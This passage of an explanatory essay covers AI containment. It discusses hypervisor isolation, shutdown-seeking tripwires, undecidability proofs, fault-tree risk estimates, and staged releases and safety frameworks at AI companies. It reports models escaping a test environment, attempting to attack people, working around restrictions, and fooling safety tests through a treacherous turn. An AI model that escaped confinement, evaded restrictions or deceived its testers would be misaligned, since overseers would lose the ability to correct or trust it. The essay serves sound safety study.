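Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people would need years to build the full container, at a cost of billions of dollars, and new kinds of AI might make it obsolete immediately. It would suit a single program on a single computer better than a system spread over many machines. It would also slow a careful developer while careless ones carried on, and it could tempt its owners into riskier experiments. Safety tests can be dangerous too. Turchin notes that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a simulated accident.

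A later paper, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), turns some of these defences into a design that engineers could build. It changes the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and controls what they can reach. A hypervisor normally shares a processor with the programs it supervises, which may let them learn about it. In Guillotine, the hypervisor has its own processor cores and memory, and no wiring lets the AI read them. The hypervisor can pause the AI, inspect its memory and examine everything it sends or receives.

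Guillotine has six levels of isolation. The first four are normal operation, restricted communication, no communication, and switching off the machines and unplugging their cables. At the fifth level the system damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and at the sixth it destroys the data centre, for example by flooding it. Any three of the seven administrators can raise the level, but lowering it takes five, so an AI that had won over four of them would still be confined. This is close to Yudkowsky's untried idea of a committee of gatekeepers.

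Guillotine needs special chips and regular inspections, and it makes an AI more expensive to run. Mickens and colleagues want governments to require it for dangerous models and to reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. They leave the hardest judgement, deciding when the AI is misbehaving, to a separate detector. They sketch several ways to build this detector but treat it as a black box. Guillotine can therefore respond quickly and forcefully to an alarm, but it does not ensure that the detector will raise one when the AI misbehaves.

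### A tripwire the AI wants to trigger

An AI that suspects one of Bostrom's tripwires can avoid it. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (March 2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examined the idea of giving an AI the primary goal of shutting down, so that it would look for the tripwire and set it off instead.

The idea has a mathematical precursor in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which studied an idealised agent that maximises its total reward and for which death is worth zero. If the agent expects ten more rewards of 0.5 each, it would lose 5 by dying, so it tries to survive. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, it expects −5 from staying alive, and dying becomes the better option. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind with complete knowledge of its environment avoids certain death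 if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative. They suggested using negative rewards as a tripwire. An AI that became competent enough to destroy itself would do so, without anyone having to specify in advance which behaviour should set the tripwire off.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes how an AI whose only final goal is to shut down might be useful. Obstacles prevent it from shutting down, and people remove them in return for work. For example, developers worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The AI would have to earn access by completing tasks, but if it learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down. Goldstein and Robinson thought shutdown was an easier goal to define than human flourishing.

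Conitzer's version has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one and communicates with people through a restricted interface. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, while the outer one is as strong as its designers can make it. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits between them. The AI's first goal is to press the button, and its second, if it cannot reach the button, is to help people. An AI of modest ability therefore helps people, while one that is becoming dangerous breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

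For this to work, an AI with any dangerous ability must be able to use that ability to reach the button easily. If developers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that triggers the shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the AI the address. If they are worried about manipulation, they can let the AI reach the button by solving puzzles about what people think and feel, as long as solving them is easier than manipulating a real person. If the puzzles are too hard, the AI can become dangerous before it is able to shut down.

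Bostrom's disguised off switch works only if the AI doesn't recognize it, whereas Conitzer's AI knows exactly where the button is and what it does, and greater intelligence helps it reach the button. Conitzer's tripwire combines capability control with motivation selection, so it depends on developers giving the AI the right goal, which Bostrom's simpler tripwires do not require.

Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. If ability is measured on a single scale and an AI becomes dangerous at 80, four things must hold. First, any AI above some lower level, say 50, must be able to leave the inner sandbox. Second, developers must test an AI between 50 and 80 before they create a stronger one. Third, that AI must press the button immediately. Fourth, the developers must then stop building stronger AIs. If all four hold, nobody ever creates an AI that reaches 80. But if ability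 jumps from 45 to 85 in one step, developers get no warning. Real AIs have many abilities, so developers would also have to foresee every dangerous combination. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them to show how much could go wrong.

The treacherous turn also threatens the third assumption, and Goldstein and Robinson admit that their proposal does not solve that problem. An AI that secretly had another goal could leave the button alone, and the developers might take this as a sign that it was still weak. Training might also fail in less sinister ways. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an AI that learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake and stays on to keep taking them. Conitzer gives the example of an AI with an earlier instruction to complete every objective. It might put off shutting down until it had finished its second task,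 and make large changes to the world in the meantime.

An AI that wants to shut down could waste time trying to reach the button, although Conitzer expects that designers could make it give up after a short attempt. A more serious problem is that people could come to depend on the AI over years of good service, and it might then find a way to the button and leave them without it. He therefore prefers puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how likely AIs are to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the existing case for expecting resistance needs substantial further assumptions and evidence.

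The fourth assumption is about how developers respond to a shutdown. When an AI shuts itself down, its developers lose a valuable product just as it has become more capable, and the quickest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. If they do this each time, they will eventually have a dangerous AI that cannot reach the button. Conitzer would restart the system only if developers had first studied the shutdown and learned something that made them comfortable continuing.

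## Can containment be proved, or its risk calculated?

Conitzer listed the assumptions that a proof of safety would need. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, the computer scientists Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no general proof is possible for a superintelligence. They start from Bostrom's table of control methods, which lists boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires alongside ways of shaping an AI's motives, and describe the weaknesses he found in these methods. They then imagine a best case in which a perfect box holds the AI while experts test it. Drawing on the theory of what computers can and cannot work out, they argue that even then the experts could never be certain that the AI was safe to let out.

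### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts to ten and stops will finish, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number without checking whether to stop will not. Other cases are much harder to predict. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so anyone who knew whether the program would stop would know whether the conjecture was true.

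The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then makes the prediction wrong, by running forever if the procedure predicts it will stop and stopping if the procedure predicts it will run forever. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare this to an author who looks up his own book in a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel, and then does the reverse.

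Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer to every case in finite time. Individual cases may still be easy to decide, like the program that counts to ten.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define two further problems. The harming problem is to decide, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. The containment problem is to stop the program if it would harm humans and otherwise let it run. A box that stops every program does not solve this problem, because it also stops harmless ones.

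The proof shows that anyone who could solve the harming problem could also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm gives the right answer for every program and input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people. T cannot harm anyone itself, because it is isolated from the outside world.
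3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. If the answer is yes, T stops. If the answer is no, T runs forever.
5. This would solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

If T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, Harm could judge HaltHarm only by settling the conjecture.

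Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program on any input and that at least one action open to it harms people. They conclude that no single procedure can contain every such machine.

The result is one of many like it. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues note that this applies to superintelligence as well as harm, so there can be no universal test for whether a superintelligence has arrived.

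This argument differs from Bostrom's. His unfriendly AI passes its tests because it has a goal and understands what the testers want. HaltHarm is a two-line program that has no goal and hides nothing.

### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, does not dispute the mathematics but argues that developers need to judge only the program they are building, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, work as specified. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

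Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard the problem is, but the example also illustrates this objection. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible, for its size, before stopping. No algorithm can identify all busy beavers. When they wrote, about 40 programs with only five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general theorem did not rule out that proof, though the decades of work it took on such tiny programs suggest how hard it might be to verify a large one.

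The added assumption about superintelligence is also open to question. CSER argues that developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. Even an AI that did run them would not have to act on the results. It could simulate any program it received and store the output on a disk, without ever taking the harmful action available to it. The second step of the proof relies on a similar assumption, that T is harmless because it is isolated, so the proof cannot show that isolation never works.

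A container can also block actions without predicting them. One reader of an early version of the paper imagined a world in which the only way to harm people was to press a big red button. No general procedure could tell whether a computer connected to the button would press it, but people could build a useful computer with no connection to it. The real world has many ways to harm people, some of which work through other people, so cutting every connection is much harder. The proof does not address this difficulty, which comes from engineering and psychology.

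Melo and colleagues propose a filter that works on a similar principle. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so each calculation ends. Developers could in principle check its answer to every possible input, but an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values. Their filter is a second program that judges each output as it appears and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. This works for any system that is certain to stop, and doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will do. Melo and colleagues also suggest building AIs from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties.

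The filter can be no more reliable than the judge, and Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty. Checking that an output is a number between 0 and 1 is easy, but to judge an oracle's advice, the second program would have to predict correctly what people would do after reading it.

Finally, the theorem rules out only a procedure that sorts harmful programs from harmless ones without error, and a procedure can be safe without meeting that standard. Developers could run only programs that someone has proved harmless. This would block some harmless programs, but it would never let a harmful one through if the proofs and the definition of harm were sound.

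Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues moved towards this position themselves. Their 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, gives the same proof and calls containment impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract instead calls "total containment" impossible. The later version adds that approximate solutions may be available, and that in the best case people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

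### Would anyone build an AI that people could verify?

CSER's objection shows that developers could build an AI whose safety they could prove. Alfonseca and colleagues have a good reason to doubt that such an AI would be very useful. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used to schedule trains. People want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which would probably require powerful sensors, general-purpose programming languages and information about the whole world. An AI that writes software must also be able to run programs that nobody has seen before. Removing these abilities would make verification easier, but might leave the AI unable to do the work people want it for.

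In a Motherboard article, Pearson (2016) raised the possibility that tests could show, with some certainty, that an AI would behave morally. Alfonseca replied that he did not think anyone could guarantee a superintelligence would be harmless. He stated this as a belief, and it goes further than the theorem.

Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) offers another defence. He accepts that the proof covers only arbitrary programs, but expects people to end up with an arbitrary AI anyway, because few researchers put safety first. A leading machine-learning conference, he notes, may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop only about 100. If safety researchers were each ten times as productive as the others, they would do about 9% of the work. He infers a 91% chance that the first general AI will come from a project that did not design it for safety from the beginning.

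Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence of who will build the first general AI. The calculation also uses "arbitrary" differently from the theorem, which covers every program anyone could write, including ones written to defeat the checker. An AI built without much thought for safety is still one particular program, and people might be able to learn a great deal about it.

Yampolskiy's underlying worry is reasonable, however. Developers train modern AIs instead of writing out their rules, and they don't design the resulting systems to be easy to verify. If developers can't prove that such a system is safe, they have more reason to contain it, and they will have to judge the container by how likely it is to fail.

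### A tree of failures

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, laid the groundwork for such a calculation. They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The event to be avoided is at the top, and the branches below show how failures could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough.

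At the top of their tree is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has improved itself. Six conditions must all hold for it to happen:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds a seed AI that can do so.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its goals.

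The first three together give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, and the last three lead it to use that advantage to cause a catastrophe. A containment failure is not enough on its own to cause a catastrophe, because an AI with safe goals could escape without doing harm.

Barrett and Baum distinguish confinement from containment, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. Confinement is a restriction built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio signals or software that limits it to answering questions. Containment is any measure that stops an AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, including measures in the outside world. For instance, other AIs might hold the AI in check, or people might enhance their own abilities enough to keep up with it. Bostrom's boxing is mostly confinement in this sense, so containment might still succeed if the box failed.

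Containment is one of the six main conditions. It fails if the AI gets past any limits on its self-improvement and the resulting superintelligence is then unrestricted, either because its developers used no restrictions or because it escaped them. Confinement appears further down the same branch, where it affects the chance of escape. Barrett and Baum count persuading or tricking a gatekeeper as escape, so the release in Bostrom's sandbox story would qualify, although the researchers open the box themselves.

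Choosing an "and" gate or an "or" gate can greatly change the calculated risk. Barrett and Baum first join the two parts of this branch with "or", but their explanation requires both failures. If each failure had a 30% chance, independently of the other, both would happen 9% of the time and at least one 51% of the time. In another part of the tree, on ways of making an AI's goals safe, they label the gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one successful measure would be enough or all would have to work.

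### When safeguards fail together

Barrett and Baum did not estimate any probabilities, because they considered many of them too uncertain. The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a calculation works.

Suppose that four of the six conditions already hold, so that only containment or the work on safe goals can prevent a catastrophe, and that each of these safeguards fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, as in Turchin's calculations, and both safeguards fail 1% of the time. A third, equally reliable safeguard would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

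But the safeguards may have a weakness in common. Suppose that both depend on the same safety tests, and that one AI in ten can fool the testers. When this happens, the developers misjudge the AI's goals and also relax its restrictions, so each safeguard fails 82% of the time. With the other nine AIs, each safeguard fails only 2% of the time. The average failure rate of each is still 10%, but the chance that both fail is now

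0.1 × 0.82<sup>2</sup> + 0.9 × 0.02<sup>2</sup> = 0.068, or 6.8%.

| Number of safeguards | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% |

A developer who measured each safeguard separately would find a 10% failure rate in both situations, so could not tell them apart. Adding a third safeguard cuts the risk by 90% if failures are independent, but by only about 20% if the safeguards share the weakness. In that case, improving the tests would help more than adding a safeguard. If only one AI in 20 could fool the tests, the risk with two safeguards would fall to 3.4%.

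Barrett and Baum describe how a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves itself too fast for people to intervene, weakens two safeguards at once. People can't keep up with the AI well enough to contain it, and they have no chance to correct its goals as it develops. A single factor can also help one safeguard while harming another. A seed AI built early might be easier to contain because its less powerful hardware would slow its improvement, but its developers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe.

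Their diagrams can represent such connections because one factor can influence several branches. For example, boards that review risky research affect both the chance that somebody builds a seed AI and the chance that it has no restrictions. To calculate the risk reliably, someone would have to estimate how strong each connection is, but there has never been a superintelligence to measure. The diagrams are more useful for finding which safeguards depend on the same thing.

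### Do researchers agree that boxing fails?

In a 2020 survey, Yampolskiy collects arguments, some of them his own, that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In one, somebody gives a perfectly obedient AI the order "Disobey!", which it cannot obey without disobeying. This proves that no machine can obey every possible order, but ignoring a contradictory order would not make a machine dangerous.

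He also argues that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence will decide, because anyone who could would be equally intelligent. Containment does not always require such predictions. If an oracle can answer only yes or no, people know the two possible answers in advance, even if they cannot predict which one it will give.

The survey also cites expert opinion on boxing, reporting that the general consensus among researchers seems to be that "confinement is impossible to successfully maintain". Yampolskiy took this sentence from his *Leakproofing the singularity*, published eight years earlier. A nearly identical one appears in his *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), where he supports it with Vinge's imagined prisoner, Chalmers's discussion of leakproof worlds and Yudkowsky's five role-play games, without having polled researchers.

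These three sources do not establish a consensus. Vinge offered only a thought experiment, Chalmers still recommended imperfect boxes for early systems, and Yudkowsky regarded his own results as anecdotal. All three also predate Bostrom's book and the container designs that followed it, some of which Yampolskiy helped to write.

The narrower claim that a box is unlikely to hold a superintelligence for long has better support. Vinge, Chalmers, Bostrom and Turchin all doubted that it could, and Yampolskiy himself thought secure long-term confinement unlikely. But these are a few authors who chose to write about boxing, and all except Vinge still saw some use for it with weaker systems or as a way to gain time.

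## How do AI companies test and release models in stages?

AI companies restrict their models to stop people from misusing them, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack, and to limit what the AI itself can do in case it acts in ways nobody intended. Bostrom's box served the second purpose, but when companies began releasing models in stages, they were thinking of misuse.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on the text of eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could write a plausible continuation, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains why the company published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce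 spam and abuse in bulk. It knew that other groups could build something similar, and hoped to give people time to discuss the consequences before that happened.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, allowing time after each to study the effects, while partners in AI and security examined the biggest ones privately. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

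| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

By August four research groups were studying the full model. Researchers at Cornell University had tested how readily people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72% found its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, although a person had helped select the samples. This made OpenAI more cautious. It still planned to release the full model within months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could change this.

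By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, readers had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. A terrorism research centre had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The company also published a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 articles come from GPT-2, and the program wrongly flags 5% of the articles people wrote. It would flag 95 articles by GPT-2 and 495 by people, so about five out of six flagged articles would be the work of people.

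Other developers had released larger models by then, so withholding GPT-2 would have achieved little. OpenAI finished the stages anyway to give later developers a complete example. MIT Technology Review reports that the company considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating.

Nine months without clear misuse was reasonable evidence about the danger OpenAI had in mind. A spammer had little reason to behave well with the August version in the hope of getting a better one in November, since thousands of other users could spoil the plan. The AI in Bostrom's sandbox story, by contrast, had a strong reason to behave well. OpenAI's stages could therefore show what people would do with a model, but they could not test whether a model was hiding its aims.

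OpenAI also could not undo a release, because anyone could download a version and keep it. If it had discovered serious misuse in August, it could only have withheld the next version.

### Safety frameworks

OpenAI worked out what evidence it wanted about GPT-2 as it went along. Companies later began to decide in advance which abilities would call for which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the policy's series of AI Safety Levels, which were loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

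The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern misuse by people, one concerns the AI itself, and the last concerns both.

| What the AI could do | Source of the danger | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | People | Filters on what users ask and what the model answers, vetted access, protection against theft of the model |
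| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of such weapons | People | The same protections over a wider range of uses, advice to governments on early detection |
| Sabotage important work in a place that relies on it | The AI | Monitoring, code review, limited access, evidence about the AI's tendencies |
| Do the work of a leading research team, or greatly speed up AI progress | Both | Logs of all critical development work, stronger security, closer study of the AI's behaviour |

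The third threshold is closest to Bostrom's concern. Anthropic expects it to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence that people use to judge its safety. At first, a developer might be able to argue that the model is not capable of serious sabotage. As models improve, the developer will have to rely more on restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

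A model passes the fourth threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also count the threshold as passed if AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast as before, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better algorithms previously made training nine times as effective each year, they would now make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

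Anthropic warns that by that point, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments and might be good at manipulating evidence. Bostrom's unfriendly AI controlled only its own answers. An AI that also helps design the test, run it and write up the results could mislead people in many more ways.

Anthropic's experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and two executives, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", decide whether it is adequate and how development and release should proceed. The board and a separate trust see the report afterwards, but their approval is needed only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Outside review is required if a model has passed the fourth threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information.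 The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

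For a model past the fourth threshold, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when the pressure to go ahead would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not committed to doing so.

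The thresholds depend on accurate tests, and tests can fail even when the model isn't deceptive. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling more to rule out that a model could automate AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

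OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model.

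Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and regularly tests whether its models are approaching them. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Most of the levels concern misuse, such as for weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. To address danger from the AI itself, the company watches for models that reason well enough that they could undermine human control. It suggests automatically monitoring these models' written reasoning, but accepts that this may stop working once a model can reason in ways people cannot follow.

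### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how a company can put such safeguards into practice. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

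Anthropic restricted access to the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible before then.

This restricted who could use the model. The model itself was less confined than Bostrom's oracle, since it was used to look for weaknesses in real software at more than 50 organisations. The arrangement addressed another of Bostrom's worries, about who would get to question a powerful oracle.

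Anthropic hoped eventually to make models of this class widely available, but first it needed filters that could detect and block their most dangerous answers. It planned to test the filters on a less capable model, where a mistake would matter less, so it was testing its safeguards in stages as well as the AI.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the general public. If a user asks about certain topics, such as some in cybersecurity, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of these safeguards, to a more restricted group. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to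 the public* (2026) reports that an Anthropic product head attributed the change to greater confidence in the safeguards.

The underlying ability remained just as dangerous. In its technical report on the two models, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview and far better than Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the filters detected the tasks and passed them to that model. A user who got past the filters could therefore use much greater abilities. Anthropic judged that getting past them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

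Unlike the published versions of GPT-2, these models run on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. If the company discovers a way round the filters, it can change the filters or withdraw the model. This makes a mistaken release easier to correct, but it cannot undo harm users have already done.

In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks for those who qualify, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic had planned something like this since 2024, when it described vetting partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. On 9 November the company released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

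This kind of vetting can work well against misuse, because Anthropic can check the record of a hospital or a software company. But it gives no information about the model. If the model had harmful aims of its own, a trustworthy customer would get a model with the same aims as everyone else's and fewer restrictions on what it could do.

### Restricting the AI itself

Companies also have safeguards against their own models, and many of these apply before release. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes sandboxes for training and testing, and further sandboxes and automatic blocks for models its staff use. The company also reviews proposed changes to its code and monitors what the models do. A new model must be reviewed before staff can use it, which matters because a model that helps write a company's software could do harm long before any customer sees it.

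In July 2026, OpenAI models left an isolated test environment and reached another company's systems. That same month, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. Filters on customers' questions would not address either incident, because no customer had asked for the harm.

OpenAI then paused training. Such a pause limits the AI by delaying a more capable model, and it gives the company time to improve its containment, but it does not make an existing model easier to contain.

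In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Babcock and colleagues had ruled out an internet connection for their proposed container a decade earlier.

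Suspending internet access makes tests less realistic, because customers use these models online. Testers can give a model copies of websites, but the model may be able to tell from them that it is in a test. A company that tests a model offline and then releases it to work online also assumes that good behaviour in the test will continue after release. Bostrom warned about this inference, though the company can still monitor the model and withdraw it.

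Anthropic later slowed its development as well. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. The company said no incident had prompted the delay. It moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A flaw that lets a thief steal a model might also help the model escape, so such repairs guard against both.

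Anthropic also agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic's fourth threshold also refers to a doubling, but the company measures it against the past pace of progress. In July it had clarified that even a dramatic boost from AI tools would not count if overall progress stayed constant, for instance because other sources of progress were slowing down.

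### A wait before building the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The legislation would also control the overall pace of development and set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models.

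AI companies already use models for many small parts of AI development, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, without people understanding or taking part in the process. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He therefore looked for a rule to separate ordinary uses from this extreme.

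He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During this time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

The waiting period serves the second purpose because it limits what the AI may do, no matter who is using it. It is much narrower than a box, since the model could still do other work, including safety research. It would give people some time to examine a model before it could influence its successor. But Anthropic's version ends on a fixed day, whatever the company has learned by then. To make the waiting period a stage in the full sense, the company would have to require some result before the model could begin the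 restricted work.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the proposal is far too weak. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape the company's control. If all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, the six waits would delay this by 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

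The real delay would probably be shorter, because progress would not stop. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to a forecasting group's model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Researchers keep using the best AI they already have during each wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

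These figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. They count more against using the wait to postpone superintelligence than against using it to examine each new system. Even if the final date moved by only four months, testers would still have 60 days with each model before it could work on the next. Those days would come just after a system exists, which is when Bostrom, in his 2026 paper, expects safety research to be most productive. Fourteen days would leave little time for tests, and even less for fixing any problems they revealed.

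Häggström also objects that Amodei will not impose the longer wait on Anthropic unless competitors do the same. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't.

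Much of this disagreement depends on what other developers would do if Anthropic stopped. If they continued at the same speed, the world would gain little time and lose whatever influence Anthropic has on their safety practices. If its decision persuaded governments or competitors to stop too, the delay could be much longer than any of these waiting periods.

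## How alike are the proposals, and who borrowed from whom?

AI companies in 2026 restrict a model, watch what it does and decide how much more to let it do. Philosophers and computer scientists described AI boxes in similar terms between 2010 and 2017. But that description would fit almost any cautious project, so the table compares the proposals on six more specific features. In the table, a stop is automatic if it needs no human decision at the time, and a rule for release must state what would be enough to justify letting the AI out.

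| Proposal | Isolation | Narrow channels | Observation | Automatic stop | Rule for release | Access widened in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
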